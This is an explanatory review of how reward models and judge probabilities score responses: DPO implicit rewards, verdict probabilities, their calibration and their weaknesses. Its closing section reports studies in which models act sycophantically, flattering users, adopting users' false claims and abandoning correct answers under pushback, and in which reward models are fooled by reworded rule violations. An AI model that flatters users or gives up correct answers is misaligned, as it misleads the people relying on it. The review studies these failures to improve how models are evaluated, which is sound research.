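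Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit rewards about 2%, which is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward almost always scored the answer that disagreed higher. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

The experiment is an extreme case. The models trained for 50 passes over 80 prompts with only eight different answers, so training did little to make them learn anything but the exact words. The experiment shows that the failure can be almost total, but not how common it is in practice.

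The researchers also trained models to say whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These models ranked the paraphrases perfectly too. The weakness therefore comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, not from using token probabilities in general.

### Judging without being able to generate

Another explanation for the gap was that an implicit reward is harder to learn. The same model both scores and generates responses, so raising the reward of a correct response also raises its probability. On this view, if writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, the implicit reward should perform worse than an explicit reward model, which only has to recognise it.

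Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses without the model learning to write correct ones. Training can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most e^(δ/β). When δ is twice β, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model's chance could still be below one in 100 million.

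They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was not. After training on 1,000 examples, the implicit reward scored the valid cycle higher in 99.3% of test pairs, and the explicit reward model did so in 98.0%. But the model behind the implicit reward produced no valid cycles when asked to write one for each network.

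This refutes the claim that a model can verify only what it can generate. A model that almost always uses commas could still, in principle, have an implicit reward that distinguishes answers that follow a no-comma rule from those that break it.

Giving the explicit model the average representation of all the response's tokens, instead of only the last token's, also did not make it behave like an implicit reward. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not make it more robust to rewording.

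### Ordinary preference data and new subjects

In the same study, researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of responses that GPT-4 had graded. They then tested the models on new pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on mathematics and code.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
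|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on every version of the general pairs. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit rewards. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more. These figures therefore don't show that implicit rewards lose more accuracy than explicit models when the wording changes.

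Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the same cause, reasoning that new pairs from the same dataset also express familiar kinds of content in unfamiliar words. This explanation is plausible but harder to verify than a direct effect of paraphrasing. Lin and colleagues, who trained on far more UltraFeedback data (about 100,000 examples), found little or no gap on new pairs from the training dataset. A larger training set contains more ways of saying the same thing, which may reduce the implicit reward's disadvantage.

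Training on mathematics produced much stronger evidence. Both kinds of reward model were right on about 97% of new pairs from the training dataset, RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues treat the mathematics problems in RewardBench as similar content in a different form. On those problems, the explicit models were right 98.8% of the time and the implicit rewards 51.5%.

The implicit rewards did better than the explicit models on some subjects they had not been trained on. After training on general conversation, they averaged 72.0% across the three mathematics and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models. After training on mathematics, they scored 74.0% on code, against 60.4% for the explicit models, but neither method did better than guessing on general conversation.

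This advantage is not dependable. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the implicit reward scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning tests and the explicit model scored 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model did better, with 83.0% against 71.7%. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset and found the opposite for mathematics and code. No one has explained when the implicit reward does better on a new subject, so a developer would have to test both methods on their subject.

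### Why preferred responses can become less probable

DPO increases the margin between preferred and rejected responses, but it can make both less probable in the process. Huang and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of both responses generally fall during training on Reddit summaries.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that such a fall is expected when training starts in the usual way. If responses come from the reference model, their average implicit reward is:

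average of β [ log P_new(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) ] = −β × KL(P_ref ‖ P_new)

The KL divergence starts at zero and becomes positive once the trained model differs from the reference model, so the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses must fall below zero. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses alone. If it learns to imitate them well, the preferred responses resemble its own output, so their average implicit reward must fall too.

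The table gives an invented example with β set to 1. It treats everything outside the preference data as one response.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 |

The preferred response still has a higher reward than the rejected one, so this counts as a success under pairwise accuracy. The three rewards average −0.26 when weighted by the original probabilities.

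In experiments on the same Reddit task, both rewards fell when the researchers fine-tuned the model on example summaries before DPO. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

A negative implicit reward therefore doesn't show that a response is bad or breaks a rule. The more serious problem is that the lost probability can go to text that was in none of the preference pairs. In the example, such text makes up half of the new model's output. If the pairs were about a rule, this text could break it in ways the pairs never covered, and its positive reward would reflect only that it became more probable.

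### Scoring individual steps

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a researcher can add up only the terms for one sentence or one step of a solution. The result, called an implicit process reward, scores part of a response using a model trained on whole responses. If this score were reliable, it could show where a response broke a rule.

The direct evidence is encouraging but slight. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and added two errors by changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. A model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave low scores to the altered words, while the scores of the other words changed little. The researchers showed only a few examples and did not count how often the lowest-scoring words are the wrong ones.

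A second experiment tested whether the model's probabilities can guide it while it writes a summary. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and continues the most probable ones. In the theory behind DPO, searching for the most probable text under an ideally trained model is equivalent to searching for high reward while staying close to the reference model. Keeping five partial summaries instead of one raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the result to the human-chosen summary by 10% to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and GPT-4 preferred them less often.

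So the probabilities of partial responses contained some useful information, but a more thorough search exploited their errors. The experiment measured the quality of the finished summary, so it doesn't show that any particular low-scoring step was wrong.

A standard explicit reward model is even less useful for locating errors. Huang and colleagues trained theirs only on the score at the token that ends the response, and found that the outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative and had no valid interpretation as rewards. In one example, these earlier outputs ranged from about −7 to 0.2 before a final score of 0.65. The implicit reward is defined at every token, but it includes changes in expected future reward, so a low value is only a reason to examine a passage.

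### Reworded violations

Dependence on particular words is a serious weakness for a rule such as "do not flatter the user". If the rejected responses in the training data flatter with phrases like "What a brilliant question", DPO lowers the probability of those phrases. A later response might say "Few people would have thought to ask this", which flatters just as much but shares almost no words with the training examples. The implicit reward may not penalise it, and the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers shows that it can even give the wrong response a higher score.

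The same dependence does little harm when every violation contains the same token. If the rule forbids commas, an implicit reward trained on the right pairs could learn to penalise them in any sentence, though a program can already check that rule.

None of these studies trained an implicit reward on compliance labels and then tested it on reworded violations, so it is unknown how much rewording would lower its accuracy at judging compliance. A developer could measure this by writing several versions of each violation, leaving some out of training, and comparing accuracy on the wordings used in training with accuracy on those left out. The developer should also test an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, because paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of explicit reward models on ordinary preference data too.

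## Asking the model for a verdict and reading its probability

The verdict probability comes from a separate question about the finished response, whereas a likelihood or a ratio depends on how probable the response's own words are. The verdict is therefore a judgment, and the model can misread the rule, overlook a violation, favour whichever option comes first, or give its answer far too high a probability. In the tests on IFEval rules, small models' verdicts were often better than likelihood at detecting obvious violations, but they were close to chance on subtle ones.

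### From a question to a number

The researcher asks the model whether the response followed the rule, then normalises the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the position where the answer would begin. But several tokens can express the same answer, because vocabularies often have separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade reasoning, adds up all the tokens for each answer before normalising:

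score = P(all "yes" tokens) / [ P(all "yes" tokens) + P(all "no" tokens) ]

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.30 to "Yes" with a leading space, 0.25 to "No", 0.05 to "No" with a leading space, and 0.10 to everything else. The score is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. A researcher who counted only the versions without a space would get 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55.

A model's written verdict carries less information than its probability. Two responses with scores of 0.55 and 0.99 would usually both get "yes", so the verdicts couldn't be used to rank them. *Auditing the Judge* excludes written verdicts from its main comparisons for this reason.

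Commercial services that return logprobs can cause a similar loss because they list only the most probable tokens. Both services that Toney-Wails and Wails used listed at most 20. If "no" isn't on the list, the researcher knows only that it is no more probable than the twentieth token. If "no" is missing from the lists for two responses, the researcher may be unable to rank them.

### Constitutional AI's preference labels

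In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's verdict probabilities. They gave a pretrained model a conversation, a principle such as choosing the less harmful response, and two candidate responses labelled (A) and (B), then ended the prompt with "The answer is:". They normalised the probabilities of the two labels, rather than those of the responses' words, and used them as targets for training a reward model, which they call a preference model.

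The researchers wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each of 182,831 comparisons. Sampling the principles made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. Each prompt included a few worked examples of the labelling task.

A label of 0.9 for one response means the model strongly favours it over the other under that principle. Like any pairwise preference, the label doesn't measure whether either response followed the principle.

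Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. Rounding matters because the target determines how far apart training pushes the two rewards. For a target t, the preference model's loss on a pair is lowest when the rewards differ by log[t / (1 − t)], which is 0.41 for a target of 0.6 and 4.6 for a target of 0.99. A target of exactly 1 has no finite optimum, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart even when the choice was close. The researchers suspect that the unrounded labels worked better because they were fairly well calibrated, and a test on separate questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness supported this.

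In a second version, the model reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, so the label that followed had a probability close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, raising any below a lower limit to that limit and reducing any above an upper limit to that limit. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more.

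With the narrower limits, a probability of 0.999 became 0.6, and the best reward difference fell from 6.9 to 0.41. Almost every probability was near 0 or 1 before clamping, so the clamped labels recorded little more than which response the model preferred. The strength of that preference came from the limits the researchers chose.

*Constitutional AI* attributes the extreme probabilities to the written reasoning. But this version also used a model trained with human feedback instead of a pretrained one, and that kind of training can make probabilities more extreme by itself. We can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

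### How well P(true) is calibrated

The expectation that these labels would be calibrated came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed models a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and called the probability of (A) P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, code and similar tasks, so the results concern whether an answer is correct, not whether it follows a rule.

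The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when it judged answers written by people, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But when it judged its own answers with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration considerably but did less to improve the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

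Models of every size were better at classifying the answers of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it classifies as valid and invalid, or that models may be overconfident about their own answers. A model that checks its own compliance may well have the same problem, since its violations include those it did not detect while writing.

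The researchers also tried showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. This helped with short answers, but less with code and worked mathematics problems. They didn't try it with rules.

A fair verdict needs a third option, "not applicable", because a rule such as "if the user asks about medicines, recommend a doctor" doesn't apply to a question about the beach. But adding this option can create another problem. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a set of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

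### What post-training changes

Most of these tests used base models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the options closely matched its accuracy, but post-training substantially weakened that match. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Hou and colleagues, describes poor calibration after preference training as universal across models and training methods.

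Some models are much more overconfident than others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Raising the temperature is sometimes enough to correct miscalibrated probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a verdict of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.999 becomes 0.94.

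The correction keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. The researchers also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

### Verdicts from recent models

Studies from 2026 suggest that this warning was justified for some models. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied models used as judges at the job site Indeed and on three public benchmarks. It reports that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in JSON, a structured data format. For three Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, confidence was higher on average for wrong verdicts than for right ones, with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49 for separating the two.

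These figures measure something different from the AUROC for compliance. Suppose a judge gives every compliant response a "yes" probability of 0.95 and every violation 0.02, apart from a few errors in which it is even more confident. Its confidence would be a poor guide to which verdicts to trust, but the "yes" probability would still rank most responses correctly. Such a judge could serve a developer who only wants to rank responses, but not one who wants to send doubtful cases to a human.

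Qi and colleagues instead estimate confidence from the judge's written reasoning. They split it into separate checks and measure, for example, whether the checks agree with the final verdict. The AUROC rose to between 0.56 and 0.70 on the Qwen3.5 models and was between 0.66 and 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini. Their method needs labelled examples to fit a regression that combines the measurements.

Asking the model to state a probability may also give better calibration than reading its token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of responses. The average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities. In the group with the lowest token probabilities, the average probability that response A was better was 0.03, but A won 31% of the time.

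This fits Wagner and Abend's argument that a model should state a probability as part of its output. But in the group of pairs where the stated probabilities averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time, less often than in the group where they averaged 0.43. The average error also gave each group equal weight, however few pairs it contained.

The order in which a judge writes its reasoning and verdict also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that could choose among four verdicts, including "conflicting" for mixed evidence. It tried to use token probabilities to see whether a judge had come close to choosing "conflicting". When the judge had to answer with a single letter, the most likely alternatives to the letter it chose were punctuation marks and word fragments. The other three verdict letters had logprobs between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion.

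The researchers then returned to the judge's usual format, in which the verdict follows a passage of reasoning. There the competing tokens were real verdicts, but the reasoning had already reached a conclusion, and the verdict token merely repeated it. *Cherry-pick Override* concludes that a near-zero probability for a verdict at this point is no evidence that the model never considered it. The same effect led Anthropic to clamp its labels in 2022. A researcher can avoid it by asking for the verdict first, which loses any benefit from reasoning, or by sampling many passages of reasoning.

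### A whole response or only its answer

Since a verdict occupies one token position, a long response doesn't automatically lower the verdict's probability. In a related comparison on reasoning problems, Li and colleagues' attention-chain study, they tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured how well several scores predicted whether the final answer was right. The first row of the table shows results for the probability of the final answer alone, given the reasoning before it. GSM8k and MATH contain mathematics problems, and BBH is a mix of logic, mathematics and common-sense questions.

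| Score | AUROC, GSM8k | AUROC, MATH | AUROC, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Average token probability, whole response | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The probability of the whole response appears to predict correctness better on the two sets of mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, because wrong solutions tended to be longer and longer responses usually have lower total probability. Averaging over tokens removed the advantage. It also disappeared when responses were closer in length, as on BBH, where examples in the prompts made responses more uniform.

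Neither probability was close to calibrated. Half the answers in the researchers' balanced data were right, so a score near 0 for every response would be off by 50 percentage points on average. The whole-response probability had a calibration error of 50.0% on both sets of mathematics problems and 45.3% on BBH. The answer's probability had only slightly lower errors, at 48.4%, 43.7% and 38.1%, because the reasoning before it inflates the model's confidence.

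Stated confidence had the lowest AUROC in this study, but stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities in the test on 490 pairs. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither method is reliably better.

### Errors in reading the answer

A verdict probability can also be wrong because of how the researcher reads it, and one cause is the order of the options. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built ConstitutionEval, a benchmark to test whether small models they had trained would follow a written constitution. Each of its 678 questions describes a situation and four possible actions, only one of which complies. In one, a man has passed every screening to donate a kidney, and his uneasy brother is helping with the paperwork. The compliant action is to complete the forms, and the other three delay or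 steer the donor's decision.

When the researchers asked their small models to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it contained. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The researchers therefore showed each question in four orders, so that every action appeared once in each position, and added up each action's log probabilities.

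Averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options removes position bias if the model's preference for a position is a fixed bonus. Suppose the content of a response favours "yes" over "no" by 1 in log-odds, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 3. With "yes" first, the log-odds are 4 and the probability of "yes" is 0.98. With "no" first, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 0.12. The average log-odds are 1, which gives 0.73, the probability without any bonus. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give 0.55. If the bonus depends on what the response contains, averaging over both orders reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

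To check that this method didn't understate performance, Minder and colleagues compared it with written answers on a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On 240 questions, the corrected logprobs picked the compliant action 92.5% of the time and the written answers did so 90.8% of the time, a difference of about four questions. On the hardest questions, the figures were 85.0% and 84.8%. Reading probabilities can therefore match asking for an answer when the model is capable and the researcher corrects for the order of the options. The comparison covers only which option got the higher probability, not whether the probabilities were calibrated. The models also chose between actions without seeing the constitution, which is different from judging a finished response against a rule.

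Probability can also go to tokens that aren't options. After the researchers trained one model further on chemistry texts, the total probability of the four letters at the answer position fell from 0.599 to 0.135, because the model had become more likely to start an ordinary sentence. Normalising over the four letters hides this drop. The researchers replaced the bare letter prompt with a question in plain English and had the model complete the phrase "The best course of action is option". Six other phrasings worked about as well, raising the model's score from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6%.

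Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, dealt with several of these problems together. He had 11 open models rate symptoms from interviews with 189 people and compared the ratings with a questionnaire those people had filled in. He ended each prompt with "Answer:". For each option, he added the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space, then normalised over the options. He also kept the total before normalising to check whether the model was using the expected format.

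For graded answers, Lin either took the most likely option or calculated the expected value. If a model gives the ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the most likely rating is 2 and the expected value is 1.9. The expected value distinguishes between responses with the same most likely rating. A researcher could use it for rules that a response can follow to varying degrees, such as "write formally".

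Even with this careful reading, small changes to the answer labels affected the results. When Lin reversed the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people a model flagged as depressed moved by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Models ranked people better when the answers were labelled with digits (median AUROC 0.78) than with letters (0.71) or reversed letters (0.66).

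The study also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how many people a model will flag at a given threshold. Two of the models had almost the same AUROC, 0.81 and 0.80, but at the standard cut-off one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80. About 30 in 100 had scored high enough on the questionnaire. A compliance score with a fixed threshold carries the same risk, because one model might flag most responses as violations and another very few, even if both rank them equally well.

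Setting the threshold with 40 labelled cases raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. But even when every model flagged the same number of people, two models disagreed about almost one person in five. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may be more consistent.

### The model as its own preference classifier

Implicit preference optimization (IPO) uses verdict probabilities to choose training data. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether a response is suitable and use the normalised probability of "Yes" as the response's score. For code, they ask whether the program is correct, works, and meets the requirements. In their example, a correct Fibonacci function scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35.

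Eight small instruction-tuned models used the probability of "Yes" to choose between responses in RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. They picked the better response in 60% to 78% of pairs on average. When the same models rated responses with a whole number up to 5, their accuracy was between 17% and 50%. Much of this gap comes from ties, which counted as failures and were common with whole-number ratings but almost never happened with the probability of "Yes".

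Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers wrote separate questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they assigned these questions at random, one Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%, far below chance, which means it usually gave the worse solution the higher score.

Garg and colleagues report that larger models consistently did better, but in their own results Llama-3.2-3B averaged 76.9% and the larger Llama-3-8B only 69.1%. On mathematics, the two scored 98.2% and 55.0%, respectively. Models specialised in mathematics also did poorly, which the researchers attribute to training that favours long reasoning over a plain "Yes" or "No".

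They then used the scores for training. For each of 4,000 prompts, a model wrote four responses, and the two with the highest and lowest "Yes" probability became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and on IFEval.

| Source of the preference pairs | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
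| No further training | 68.0% | 40.1% |
| Model's own "Yes" probability | 78.2% | 39.2% |
| Model's own whole-number ratings | 69.6% | 29.3% |
| Trained reward model | 77.4% | 31.7% |

Training the model on its own verdicts made its answers more popular but no better at following rules. The small drop on IFEval is well within the error for 500 prompts. This makes sense because the questions were about general suitability, not any particular rule. Training on verdicts also avoided the large drop that followed training on the other two kinds of preference. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so these differences need confirmation.

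### Predicting the user's next remark

Another variant replaces the direct question with an imagined reaction. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote remarks that a pleased or displeased user might make after reading a response. Some concern instructions directly, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." Others concern whether the response was interesting or showed understanding. There are ten pleased and ten displeased remarks in each of the three groups, and the score is:

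average log P(pleased remark | request, response) − average log P(displeased remark | request, response)

This measures the likelihood of fixed remarks, not of the response. The remarks are the same for every response, so their length and word frequency don't favour one response over another. The response's wording affects the score only by changing what the user might write next.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score picked the preferred response in 66.4% of pairs on average across eight benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the log-likelihood of the response under the same model. Accuracy fell to 57.5% with only the displeased remarks and to 54.7% with only the pleased ones, likely because some responses make any short remark from the user more probable, and the subtraction removes that effect.

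Leaving out the remarks about instructions lowered accuracy to 64.6%, but leaving out those about how engaging the response was lowered it by almost the same amount. The score therefore combines compliance with general appeal. Zhang and colleagues did not report the accuracy with only the remarks about instructions, which would have been closer to a test of rule-following.

They also trained the scoring model on 100,000 pieces of feedback, which they had rewritten to sound like a user's remarks. This raised average accuracy to 71.0%. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3% on the seven benchmarks that didn't overlap with its training data.

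Using the score from the original models to create preference pairs for DPO gave mixed results. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%.

The method assumes that the user's satisfaction reflects whether the assistant followed the rule. That is reasonable when the user wrote the rule. But if a developer has told the assistant not to give drug doses, a user who asks for one may well reply to a proper refusal with "You didn't adhere to my instructions," and the score would fall because the assistant followed the rule.

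## Sycophancy: when the user's wishes and the rule conflict

Sometimes a response pleases the user because it breaks the rule. For example, a developer may write "do not flatter the user" in the prompt of an assistant whose users hope for praise. If training rewarded agreement, the flattering answer becomes more probable, so it can get a likelihood score typical of good behaviour. Studies have found that a user's stated opinion can change token probabilities substantially, at least in older and smaller models. These studies tested agreement on factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery.

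### How flattery affects each score

Suppose a user shares a weak poem, calls it their best work and asks whether it is ready to publish. The prompt contains the rule "do not flatter the user". Two possible responses are "It's wonderful, and it's ready to publish" and "It needs another draft first." The table gives invented numbers for a model whose preference training rewarded agreement.

| Quantity | Flattering response | Candid response |
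|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood before preference training, rule in the prompt | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Log-likelihood after training, rule in the prompt | −10.0 | −15.0 |
| Log-likelihood after training, no rule in the prompt | −9.0 | −15.5 |
| Rule-conditioned ratio | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Implicit reward (constant of 0.1) | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Verdict probability | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The trained model assigns the flattering response a likelihood about 150 times that of the alternative. The implicit reward is also higher for the flattering response, because training made flattery more probable.

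The rule-conditioned ratio ranks the two responses correctly, but only if the rule changes the model's behaviour. The model's general tendency to flatter raises the flattering response's likelihood with and without the rule, so most of that effect cancels in the ratio. If the model ignores the rule, both ratios are close to zero and their order means little.

A model that treats praise as ordinary politeness may overlook the flattery when asked for a verdict. In the table, the verdict ranks the responses correctly, but both would pass a cut-off of 0.5.

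### Whether human preferences reward agreement

The best-known evidence that preference data can favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held constant.

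Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

The researchers also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

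The 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers made the answers. They used a preference model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates, whereas people wrote brief corrections without details. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison with fuller corrections. Crowd-workers who saw the sycophantic answers beside these fuller corrections also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

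Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses contained fewer wrong answers that matched the user's belief and repeated the user's mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, repeating mistakes became more common, as did biased feedback on the user's work. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so preference training wasn't its only source.

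*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with a grader that separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. For each of three preference datasets, the researchers calculated how often the preferred response was more validating than the other, minus how often it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

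The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Raters then favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one (−2.3). Training an implicit reward on Chatbot Arena would therefore push it much more towards favouring unwarranted agreement than training it on Community Alignment would.

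These datasets show what raters preferred, which only partly explains how a trained model behaves. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their combination.

### How far a stated opinion moves the probabilities

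*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggestion, and examined the token probabilities of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano. On one question, the model assigned the correct option a probability of 63.7% and a wrong option 20.7%. When the student asked whether that wrong option was right, the correct option fell to 1% and the wrong one rose to 98.9%, a shift of 5.7 in the log-odds between them.

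That example is extreme. In 18.8% of cases, GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned, and GPT-4o did so in 4.4%. Probabilities generally moved towards the options that students mentioned, but much less when an option was already very implausible or almost certain.

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) measured how a false claim from a supposed expert changed models' answer probabilities on 1,302 questions. For example, a physician might say confidently that option B was correct. GPT-4's probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 on average, and its probability for the asserted option rose by 0.69. For GPT-4.1, the changes were only 0.01 and 0.02. The researchers softened all the probabilities with a temperature chosen for each model, so these are not raw values.

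In this test, GPT-4 adopted the false claim 80% of the time, while the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did so 10% and 4% of the time. But a low rate of changed answers doesn't show that the user's claim has little influence on a model.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that a user's claim changes a model's answer only if it moves the log-odds by more than the model's initial lead for that answer. If a claim moves them by 2, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 5 doesn't, although the claim affected both equally. The researchers measured the lead and the movement separately in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants.

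Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. When a claim came before the question, the assistants changed their answers less often than the base models did, mainly because their leads were larger. Claims already influenced the base models, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's, so this form of deference existed before any preference training.

When the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, while every later version gave it up more often than its base model did. Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. The later versions adopted a wrong option in 61% to 100% of cases when the user suggested it after their answer, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

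All these measurements come from a single answer token, so they may not apply well to models that reason before answering. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to predict from a reasoning model's activations whether it would agree with the user. Across four models, the probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, and 73% to 78% accurate by the sentence where the model committed to the user's view. Agreement seems to build during the reasoning, so a probability measured before the reasoning starts would miss much of the effect.

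### Whether calibration suffers

A false claim can badly damage calibration on the questions it affects. In Celebi and colleagues' test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%, yet its confidence averaged 95% in the wrong answers it adopted and 87% in its correct ones. A developer who sent only low-confidence answers to a human would miss most of these errors.

It is less clear whether training a model to be sycophantic harms its calibration in general. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Despite the paper's title, the model's calibration error on 1,000 ordinary questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

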